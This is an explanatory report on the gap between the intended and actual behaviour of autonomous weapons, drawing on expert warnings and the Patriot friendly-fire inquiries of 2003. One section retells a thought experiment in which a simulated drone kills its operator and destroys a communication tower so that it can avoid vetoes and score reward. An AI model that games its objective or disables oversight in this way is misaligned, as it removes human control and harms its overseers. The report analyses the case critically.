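# Autonomous weapons: the gap between intended and actual behaviour

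## What can differ between intention and behaviour

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further intervention by an operator. People build the weapon, decide to use it and switch it on, but its sensors and software then determine which object it strikes and when. Armed forces have relied on such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles, and some also use drones that search for targets on their own. As with every machine, what the weapon does in the field can differ from what its designers and operators intended. The difference is harder to catch in an autonomous weapon because nobody has to approve the target before the weapon fires.

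### Which weapons count

The definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses almost the same one. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the weapon carries a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle, and that a sensor reading that fits the profile triggers the strike. So the user does not pick the particular object that is struck, and probably will not know beforehand which one it will be.

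In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons at talks in Geneva (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes the UN expert group's wording, which is close to the American definition but adds that the weapon can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks told delegates that the test is what a system can do, whatever purpose its makers intended.

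None of this requires the weapon to be very intelligent. The British Ministry of Defence used to call a system autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". This let it declare that it had no autonomous weapons, a use of the definition that Lundgren and Wood criticise. Under the broader definition, a weapon only has to match sensor readings to a target profile. Much of the gap between intended and actual behaviour arises because a profile can represent only a small part of a commander's intent.

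Real systems differ in whether a person picks the individual target and in how much variety the weapon meets once it is active. Ship defence guns such as the American Phalanx pick their own targets but meet very little variety, because they fire at fast objects coming towards the ship. Air defence missiles such as Patriot do similar work at longer range. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by Boulanin and Verbruggen for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found that most weapons able to acquire and engage targets autonomously were defensive systems like these. Humans supervised them, and militaries meant them to fire on their own only when a person would react too slowly. The ICRC describes much the same practice today, usually in places without civilians.

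Some drones follow a target that a person chose. The operator marks a vehicle on a screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone through the last part of the flight (terminal guidance). The U.S. Department of Defense classes such weapons as semi-autonomous, and the ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it locks on to a pre-defined target. These drones can still go wrong in related ways, for instance if the software loses the marked vehicle and follows a nearby one instead.

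The American category of "semi-autonomous" weapons also includes some missiles that are launched before their seekers have found a target. The operator relies on tactics to make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. Classifying these missiles as semi-autonomous therefore depends on the operator's forecast of what will be on the ground some minutes later, which can be wrong.

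Drones that choose their own targets are at the far end of the range. The main type is the loitering munition, which circles over an area and attacks what its software selects, although many loitering munitions leave that choice to an operator. People set the area, the flying time and the category of target beforehand, but that does not make the weapon semi-autonomous. The American directive and the chair of the UN talks make nearly the same distinction. If personnel have identified a particular formation of tanks, a person has chosen the target, whereas "tanks of this model" is a class from which the weapon chooses. These drones also encounter the widest variety of objects, since a road or a village contains far more kinds than the air in front of a warship.

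### Repeatable is not the same as predictable

The simplest autonomous weapon is a landmine, which Boulanin and Verbruggen use as an example of a hand-written rule: if the weight on the mine is between X and Y kilograms, detonate. An air defence system may have hundreds of rules about speed, height and heading, but an engineer can in principle still read them and work out what the program will do for any input. The engineer still can't tell from the rules what the weapon will hit. A mine that detonates under a soldier will also detonate under a farmer of the same weight, because it senses only weight. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that simple rules succeed only where the sensors can observe everything that matters.

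Nobody can write such a rule for "fuel truck in a camera image", because the pixels change with angle, light and dirt. Engineers therefore often use machine learning for target recognition, the sorting of sensor data into targets and non-targets. They collect many thousands of labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the outputs match most of the labels. The result is a formula that takes an image $x$ and gives a score $f_\theta(x)$ for each kind of object, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. Engineers can read every number in $\theta$ and still have no usable description of what the model treats as a truck.

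A learned model whose parameters no longer change gives the same output every time it receives the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware or a random step that the designers put in on purpose. If it gives an image a score of 0.83 for "tanker", the score may look like a guess, but it comes from fixed arithmetic and will be the same each time the model processes the identical file. For such models, this corrects a distinction in Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018). *Disruption Anticipated* separates automated systems, which follow if–then rules and always give the same output for the same input, from autonomous systems, which reason from probabilities and may respond to one input in several ways.

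Predictability is a stronger property because it requires that someone can tell in advance what the model will do with an input nobody has tried. Two flights over the same truck never produce the same pixels, so nearly every input in the field is new. Even for grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, there are $256^{10000}$ possibilities, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Engineers test the model on a tiny fraction of these and infer its answers to the rest.

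People usually assume that a model that labels one image correctly will also label a nearly identical one correctly. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe an experiment in which this assumption failed. Researchers altered a picture of a lion too slightly for a human eye to notice, and the software labelled it a library. In another experiment, researchers produced images that people could not recognise as anything, and the software identified them as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence. Both teams deliberately sought such images, so the experiments show that these errors exist, but not how often they occur on an ordinary road. Human intuition is a poor guide to these errors because a person would not mistake a lion for a library.

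Predictability is also different from understandability. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) treats them as two requirements for military AI, which should do what people expect and do it for reasons they can follow. A model may behave very regularly in familiar conditions even though nobody can explain why.

Learning during use is a third property that sometimes gets mixed in with these. Most fielded weapons do not learn during use. Their training ends before the mission and their parameters stay fixed during it, though the maker may install a retrained model later. The evidence that this is true of most weapons is an argument rather than a count. Lundgren and Wood reason that a weapon able to rewrite its own program in real time could almost certainly not pass the testing that militaries must complete before fielding it. The ICRC goes further and considers weapons likely to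 be unlawful if their functioning changes after an attack begins. A learned model can still behave in unexpected ways when its parameters are fixed.

### One order, followed to the road

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, which describes the commander's intent as an expression of "the operation's purpose, method and end state". In an invented example, a commander gives the order "destroy the fuel truck on this road." The purpose is to keep an enemy tank company from refuelling before dawn, and the desired end state is a row of tanks that cannot move, but the order contains only the method. A patrol that found the truck already empty would probably report back and ask what to do, whereas a drone would do so only if people had built it to.

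Engineers wrote the drone's requirement years before tonight's mission. The drone had to find tanker trucks, by day or night, inside an area the operator draws, and strike the best match within thirty minutes. A company then built a system to meet that requirement, with a camera, a trained recognition model and navigation software. Tonight the operator draws a box around six kilometres of road, picks "tanker" from a menu and launches the drone.

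Suppose the drone hits a milk tanker. The milk tanker was a tanker truck inside the box and the best match, so the drone met its requirement in full, but the strike did not achieve the purpose behind it. The purpose would also go unmet if the drone struck the right truck after it had refuelled the enemy's tanks, or if the enemy carried the fuel in drums on a flatbed and the drone found nothing to attack. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives a similar case, in which a civilian bus carries troops for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike, looking the same throughout. For this reason the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, where appearance is a much better guide to status. A drone required to hit warships could still meet its requirement without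 achieving the purpose, but in fewer ways.

A system can also fail to meet a sound requirement. For example, it might strike a cement lorry on a clear day, in conditions that the requirement covers. The recognition model may have given the lorry's rounded drum a higher score than the fuel truck behind it. Or the model may have worked well, but a programming error moved the operator's box 300 metres sideways, onto a parallel road.

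Now suppose the drone passed every trial, but the trials took place on a dry range with clean vehicles. On the night itself, the fuel truck is muddy and under netting, smoke from a burning wreck drifts across the road, and the drone gives its highest score to a water truck. This is an example of distribution shift, the machine-learning term for a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists misclassified targets under unfamiliar conditions among the risks of AI-powered weapons. Thin or one-sided data make such conditions more common, and *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists the quality, availability and bias of data among the causes of unpredictable outcomes.

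Distribution shift is a bigger problem for weapons in war than for, say, delivery robots, because opponents deliberately cause it with decoys, jamming and camouflage. One precaution is to limit use to an operating envelope, the stated range of places, conditions, targets and times for which an authority has approved the weapon. This helps only to the extent that someone can tell when the weapon has left the envelope.

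The last possibility is that the operator misjudges what the weapon will do, even though the requirement is sound, the machine works correctly and the weather is normal. In one such case, the operator has spent an hour watching one tanker truck on reconnaissance video and assumes that the drone will attack that truck. In fact, the drone will attack whichever tanker in the designated area scores highest, and a second tanker has just turned onto the road. The operator has confused a target chosen by a person with a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. Better training or a clearer display might have prevented this mistake.

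These four sources of the gap overlap. If the system had been required to work in smoke, the mistake with the water truck would also count as a failure to meet the requirement. One bad strike can also have several sources, such as a vague requirement that also misled the operator. Distinguishing the sources is still useful because they need different remedies.

### Checking the weapon, and naming what went wrong

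Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Done well, it would expose the problems with the cement lorry and the shifted box. It would miss the problem with the milk tanker, because the drone met its written requirements in that case. Validation is meant to find that kind of problem by checking that a system that meets its requirements also serves its real purpose. Test and evaluation means running the system under chosen conditions and judging the results against that purpose. It can supply evidence for both verification and validation, and it may also reveal what operators misunderstand if ordinary operators take part. How well it deals with distribution shift depends on who chooses the conditions and how varied those conditions are.

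The American directive requires all of these activities but does not define them. It does define an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Behaviour can also differ from intention when no force is used, as when the fuel travels in drums and the drone circles until its battery runs out. Counting only unintended engagements would therefore favour a drone that never fires. The U.S. Department of Defense acknowledges this trade-off, noting that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets.

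The directive's term "failure" also covers any inability of a system to perform "as intended or designed", including through coding errors, human mistakes and enemy decoys. Whether the milk tanker case counts as a failure depends on how the "or" is read, because the drone performed as designed but not as the commander intended.

Some terrible strikes involve no gap between intended and actual behaviour, and more reliable software would make them worse. If an operator sets the target area around a village market to kill the people in it, the weapon does what its user wants and the problem is deliberate misuse. If a commander orders a strike on a tanker that he knows supplies only a hospital, and the drone hits that tanker, it carries out an unlawful order as intended.

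Ordinary mechanical failure is harder to classify. An engine may stop and drop the drone into a field, or the fuze may not go off. Nobody intended this, but shells and guided missiles fail in the same way, and the weapon's autonomy does not cause the failure. However, if a broken part supplies data to the software, such as a cracked lens or a drifting compass, it can lead a working recognition model to the wrong vehicle. That fault counts as part of the gap between intended and actual behaviour because it changes which target the weapon selects.

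## Expert warnings and the reasons given for them

The four sources of the gap explain how an autonomous weapon can go wrong, but not how often it will. Armed forces rarely publish what they know about that, so public debate has relied heavily on expert judgement. Many experts have warned that these weapons will do things their users did not intend.

The warnings mix three claims: failures will be frequent, failures will be of kinds nobody foresaw, and one failure will repeat across every copy of a weapon. Any of these can be true without the others. Fog, for example, is a well-known problem that could make a weapon fail one time in ten, while a failure that no engineer imagined might occur only once in a million uses.

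### Who gave the warnings

Paul Scharre made the most detailed case in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), which he wrote at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. He had served as a US Army Ranger and then led the Pentagon working group that drafted the first American directive on autonomous weapons. In the report, he left law and ethics aside and asked how the risk of an autonomous weapon differs from that of a similar weapon whose operator approves each target.

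UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) draws on the history of industrial accidents. Arthur Holland Michel later wrote two reports for the institute, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) on predictability and *Known Unknowns* (2021) on data. He came to the subject from policy research, having founded the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College (Spazian and Holland Michel, *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2023).

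Other critics have worked with the technology. Laura Nolan, a software engineer, left Google in 2018 over its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. In a 2019 interview with the *Guardian*, she warned of large-scale accidents. Mary Cummings was one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots and now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, she bases her argument on the crash records of self-driving cars. The ICRC bases its warnings on the law of war, while Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, speaks as a developer of AI models.

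These warnings are less independent than their number suggests, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Scharre attended the expert meeting that UNIDIR's 2016 paper drew on, and he thanks UNIDIR's John Borrie for comments on his own report. Both works take their main theory from the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*.

### Failures will be frequent

Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable.

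The statement came out of a contract dispute in which the department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its exclusions for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael replied that Amodei wanted "to personally control the U.S military". That objection is about who should decide, and is irrelevant to how often a model makes mistakes.

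Amodei's warning is worth taking seriously because a developer sees far more of its models' errors than outsiders do, and because he was admitting a limitation of his own product at the risk of losing a customer. But he published no error rate and named no task on which the models had failed, so outsiders cannot check how unreliable he meant when he called them "not reliable enough". He also limited the claim to the models of February 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. He was writing about general-purpose models, whereas a drone that looks for fuel trucks would more likely carry a small recognition model trained for that one job, which could be better or worse at it.

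Cummings has figures, though for self-driving cars rather than weapons. She sorted their 2023 crashes in California by cause. In half of them, the car appears to have braked hard for an obstacle that did not exist, and the driver behind ran into it. Another 33 per cent followed unexpected actions by other people. In 10 per cent, the car failed to detect an obstacle, and in 7 per cent it detected obstacles correctly but planned badly.

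These figures are shares of crashes, so they don't measure how often the cars crash. Even if the cars crashed only once in ten million miles, half of those crashes could involve phantom obstacles. Cummings compares the share of crashes in which the car was struck from behind with the share for human drivers, around 30 per cent, but this shows only that self-driving cars crash differently. She calls the false detections "possible", since a rear-end collision doesn't show whether the software had detected something that wasn't there.

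Her evidence on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, is weaker. She cites studies from 2020 to 2024 in which models such as GPT-4 struggled with spatial reasoning and mathematics. Current models do research-level mathematics, so those results are a poor guide to a weapon someone might build now. The studies also did not address how such a model would perform against an enemy trying to fool it.

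Scharre does not claim that failures will be frequent. He assumes that the weapon does its job under most conditions, and allows that it may fail less often than a weapon under human control. His claim is that failures are inevitable over a long enough time, which is compatible with a very low rate. If a weapon has a probability $p$ of a mistaken strike each time it meets an object it should leave alone, and it meets $n$ such objects, the chance of at least one mistake is

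$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at one in 100,000 and $n$ at one million, the chance of at least one mistake is above 99.99 per cent, and the expected number of mistakes is ten. The formula simplifies by treating each encounter as independent. Still, a commander who uses thousands of these weapons should expect bad strikes, even if an engineer can truthfully call the weapon highly reliable.

The first cause Scharre gives for such mistakes is ordinary programming errors. He cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would presumably never affect a target. NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's code, but the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre considers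 the same labour unfeasible for much larger programs.

In its announcement of the report *Known Unknowns*, UNIDIR (2021) gave distribution shift on the battlefield as a reason why users cannot always expect a system to perform as it did in tests. This is a good reason to expect more failures in the field than on the test range, though how many more depends on the weapon and where it is used.

### Failures will be of kinds nobody foresaw

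Perrow developed his theory from accidents such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre retells. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, and that system shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. Then a relief valve opened to let off pressure and stuck open. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes.

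Each fault was simple and preventable, but Perrow argued that nobody could have foreseen the combination. He expected such accidents in systems with many hidden connections between parts and "tight coupling", which means that one step triggers the next without leaving time for a person to intervene. UNIDIR adds that backup systems can make things worse, because every extra part can interact with the rest. It also doubts that a human supervisor is a dependable backup, since a person who cannot observe what the software is doing cannot correct it in time.

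This theory may not fit every autonomous weapon. An air defence network, with its radars, data links and launchers, resembles a power plant fairly closely. A single drone searching for a fuel truck has fewer parts that could trigger failures in one another, and surprises are more likely to come from what it encounters on the road below. Scharre covers this case by also counting unexpected interactions with the environment. His best example, taken from a retired general's remarks on CNN, is a group of eight F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The date line was well known, but no test had revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

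Holland Michel applies the argument to sensor data. He calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", and Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, for which he was interviewed, describes the practical consequences. If testers discover that a targeting camera mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error. But if no test included several hot radiators close together, and an infrared sensor mistook them for people, the soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting. A confident demonstration also offers little reassurance. In October 2020 an executive at a military sensor company demonstrated software that could tell military from civilian vehicles, but in the same video it marked a walking person and a tree as identical targets.

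The crash data from California are the best quantitative support for this claim. Cummings reports that developers had anticipated only the two rarer types of crash, missed detections and planning mistakes. If she is right, 83 per cent of the crashes were of types that became apparent only once the cars were on public roads. In one of them, in San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car braked and hit her, then pulled over to the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. It had no sensor that could detect a person below it.

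These cases show that competent people miss important failures before deployment, but they don't show that the failures were "unforeseeable". Cummings also writes that researchers have long known that a car's sensors and software can detect obstacles that aren't there. The error was therefore familiar, and the surprise was that it would account for so many of the crashes. Similarly, a tester with the right checklist could have flown a simulated F-22 over the date line and found the fault.

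Supporters of a rival theory point to "high reliability organisations", such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres, which do very dangerous work with few accidents because their people constantly look for small failures and correct them. UNIDIR replies that these methods depend on people who can watch the system, whereas an autonomous weapon may operate out of contact. A commander may even prefer to keep it out of contact, because radio silence preserves surprise. The weapon also faces an enemy who is trying to make it fail, which air traffic controllers do not normally have to deal with.

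Scharre thinks people may be able to predict a complex weapon's behaviour in most conditions, but that it is difficult to find the boundary beyond which it fails. The ICRC considers this difficulty legally important because commanders must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active. In its view, they cannot do so for behaviour that nobody can foresee, however rare. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty banning weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain.

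"Sufficiently" is hard to turn into a test. UNIDIR wrote in *Mystery Machines*, its announcement of *The Black Box, Unlocked*, that it was not clear enough how anyone could measure or enforce an appropriate threshold.

### One failure will repeat across every copy

Scharre argues that weapons running identical software might all make the same mistake, while thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do so. He reaches this argument through the idea of "damage potential", the harm a malfunctioning weapon can do before a person can stop it.

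Scharre considers what would happen if the software shared by weapons that home in on enemy radars started to mistake friendly radars for hostile ones. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a place the operator chose, so it could hit a friendly radar only if one were in view during that time. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a friendly radar, but it has one warhead and can make only one mistake. A reusable drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake until it ran out of them. If the drone had to ask an operator before each shot, the operator could stop it after the first bad one. Scharre then asks what would happen if every weapon of the type were in the air at once with the same fault.

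An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose 1,000 drones each have a one-in-1,000 chance per day of striking the wrong thing. If they fail independently, there will be about one bad strike a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is roughly one in nine million. Suppose instead that the same condition triggers the fault in all of them, and that it arises on one day in 1,000. The average is still one bad strike per day, but all 1,000 happen on a single day and none on the other 999. Someone who looked only at the average or the first hundred days would probably not notice the difference.

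Real fleets will lie between these extremes, because a shared fault does harm only where its trigger is present. All eight F-22s met the trigger because they crossed the same line together. Drones over different roads would film different trucks in different light, so only some would record the image that triggers the fault. Triggers that affect a whole front, such as a snowfall, a software update or a new decoy that the enemy mass-produces, are more worrying. Nolan said in 2019 that the likelihood of disaster would rise with the number of machines in an area.

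Cummings reports that Waymo had to recall all its self-driving cars because they kept driving around stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States. The whole fleet shared the software at fault, so one correction could also fix every car, whereas retraining thousands of human drivers is slow and unreliable. Whether a shared fault is worse than scattered human errors depends partly on how quickly somebody notices it.

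The claim that one failure could occur across a whole fleet conflicts with an argument that some of the same critics make. Cummings blames many failures on the "inherent non-determinism" of neural networks, and UNIDIR likewise described machine-learning systems as stochastic, meaning partly random, in a 2016 paper. But a recognition model with fixed parameters gives the same output for the same input, which allows the same failure to occur across a fleet. If the errors were random, identical weapons facing identical scenes would often err at different times, and mass failure would be less likely.

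### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about a weapon turning on its user is a thought experiment. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's account, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites but needed a human operator's approval for each strike. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to send the refusals. News outlets around the world reported this as the result of a test, but within days Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the air force had never run such a simulation.

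The story is a good illustration of a badly chosen objective. Suppose the drone earns 10 points per site, there are ten sites, and the operator vetoes three of them. An obedient drone scores 70, and a drone that first kills the operator scores 100. With a penalty of 50 points for killing the operator, that strategy scores only 50, which is less than obeying. But destroying the tower carries no penalty and still leads to 100. The designers have penalised one way around the veto without rewarding obedience to it, so in this report's terms, the requirement misses the purpose. UNIDIR's 2016 paper had quoted a definition of machine-learning accidents whose first example is specifying the wrong objective. That definition comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author was Dario Amodei.

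The story is not evidence that a weapon would behave this way, because its inventor chose the ending. In a real simulation, the drone could learn to attack the operator only if the programmers had made the operator a possible target and the drone had tried the attack during training and scored more points as a result. Hamilton said the air force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, but only an experiment could show how often training produces such behaviour and whether ordinary precautions prevent it. The story also has little to do with target recognition in many weapons, because training rewards those models for labelling images correctly, not for destroying targets.

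### The case against the warnings

Human soldiers also kill the wrong people, sometimes on purpose, so critics of autonomous weapons must show more than that the weapons will make mistakes. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, argued that autonomy could improve matters. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, misidentified targets are the leading cause of inadvertent engagements, and more accurate recognition software could reduce them. Scharre cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin for a similar view.

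This is a strong reply to the claim that failures will be frequent, because the failure rate only matters in comparison with the alternative. It does not answer the claim about repeated failures, because a fleet could make fewer mistakes than human crews on average and still cause a catastrophe that human crews would not, as in the example of the 1,000 drones. The commission's judgement also covers only systems that are "properly designed and tested" and whose use a human has authorised. Much of the critics' disagreement is about whether anyone can test these systems properly.

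Supporters can also point to the US military's experience developing, testing and deploying munitions that could complete an attack by themselves after a human fired them (CNAS, 2021). But that experience is less reassuring for drones over roads and villages, which meet far more varied conditions.

The best answer to the claim about unforeseen failures is to restrict weapons to a narrow range of operating conditions, and even critics largely accept this. Scharre thinks that the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable in limited, controlled settings, and that militaries could already use some autonomous weapons lawfully under the sea, where there are no civilians. The ICRC wants treaty limits on targets, duration, area and situations of use for every autonomous weapon that it would not ban. But it also sees militaries loosening the constraints they have observed so far, so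 the good behaviour of tightly restricted weapons may be weak evidence of how later ones will behave.

Cummings places generative AI in weapons in her highest category of risk, but she opposes a ban, which she considers impractical because the same AI runs in household devices and commercial aircraft. She recommends far more physical testing instead, since simulation alone might never have exposed the most common car crashes. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American research organisation CNA, asks both sides to support their arguments with evidence and to consider how AI might improve the conduct of war.

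In their November 2026 paper, Lundgren and Wood object to Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard's definition of an autonomous weapon. Taddeo and Blanchard describe it as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states and "may also" have some ability to change its transition rules, the rules that take it from one state to the next. Lundgren and Wood read this as including weapons that learn during use. They consider such weapons unlawful to field, so they say the definition settles the debate before it begins. They add that Taddeo and Blanchard's later critiques of autonomous weapons depend on the assumption that these weapons keep learning.

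The objection works against any critique that depends on learning in use. But the definition seems looser than Lundgren and Wood suggest. The words "may also" make the rewriting of rules optional, and software that updates its estimate of a truck's position changes its internal state without learning anything. More importantly, most of the warnings in this section do not depend on learning in use. The F-22 software followed ordinary rules, and Holland Michel's argument about battlefield data applies equally to a model whose parameters stay fixed. The objection applies somewhat more to UNIDIR's 2016 paper, because some of its concern is about systems that optimise themselves.

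### What each claim predicts

Experts can show that a kind of failure is possible and explain how it would happen, and one real case, such as the date line incident, is enough for that. Reasoning alone cannot give them a failure rate, though, and there were few cases to count when the earlier warnings appeared. Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". The ICRC now describes their deployment as a fact of contemporary conflicts, so at least some of the predictions can be compared with events.

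If failures are frequent, the number of wrong strikes per engagement should be high, and higher than for human crews with the same task. Checking this requires a count of all engagements, including those that went well, rather than just a list of accidents. Scharre's weaker claim, that failures are inevitable eventually, is nearly impossible to refute because even ten years without an accident would be compatible with it.

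If autonomous weapons fail in ways nobody foresaw, investigators should mostly find causes that were missing from earlier test reports and hazard lists. The claim is weaker if they mostly find problems that people knew about and didn't fix, such as the poor friend-or-foe identification behind one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. In that case, fixing known defects would do more good than searching for unknown ones.

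If every copy of a weapon's software can fail in the same way, several weapons running the same version should make the same error under similar conditions. Researchers can look for part of this effect outside combat by giving many recognition models the same difficult images and measuring how often they make the same mistake. Detecting it in the field would require a record of which software version each weapon was running when it struck the wrong target.

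## Accident investigations of older automated weapons

The best-documented failures of automated weapons killed the wrong people and led to an official inquiry. Investigators can question the crew, examine the wreckage and read the weapon's recordings, and their findings sometimes overturn the first account. After the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US military officer, told the public that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its air corridor. The inquiry contradicted him on both points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

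*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software's part in military accidents, observes that military operators usually staff accident inquiry boards and tend to avoid questions about the system's design. The official Vincennes report refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system.

### The Tornado

The US Army's Patriot system uses a ground radar, a control station and launchers to shoot down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its mission was to destroy ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, though crews could fire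 in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

In the early hours of 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, reports that as the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer compared the jet's flight profile with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The criteria were very broad because they covered many different missiles available around the world, and the descending jet met them.

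The battery also sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code. The battery received no reply, which the computer treated as a further sign of a hostile missile. The crew's screen displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They launched a missile, in line with their rules of engagement, and it killed both men in the Tornado.

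The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. The equipment had passed a test by ground staff before the engines started. The missile battery could also have sent a query in a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry counted the missing codes among eight contributory factors, although having them would have made no difference if the power failure had completely disabled the Tornado's IFF.

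The battery's isolation also contributed. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, in which the Tornado would probably have looked like a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

A person approved this launch, so the engagement was not fully autonomous. But human approval added little protection because the crew had almost no information except the computer's classification. The gap between intended and actual behaviour came mainly from an overly broad requirement. The software correctly applied criteria written for every known missile, but the crew needed protection only from those Iraq might have. Being cut off from headquarters with friendly aircraft overhead made this worse. The operators also relied too heavily on the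 classification, as they had been trained to recognise generic threats, not false alarms. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, since its flight path was about to change.

### The F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, killing no one. About a week after that, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes this second shootdown in detail. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and took part in the laboratory's study of the accidents.

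After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a check before any launch. They kept the Patriot batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, because radar interference had created a false track. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce such "ghost tracks".

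The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode and already had a target, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker, which found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

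Of the accidents discussed here, this one most closely resembles the failure of an autonomous weapon, because nobody approved the F/A-18 as a target. The gap had two sources. The system failed a basic requirement by reporting a missile that wasn't there, and the officer misjudged what the batteries would do when he gave the order. The precaution commanders added after the first accident contributed to the second, because it meant that an order that sounded like preparation caused the batteries to fire.

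An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair. He thinks the board judged with hindsight, and that the crews in both accidents had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Misplaced trust

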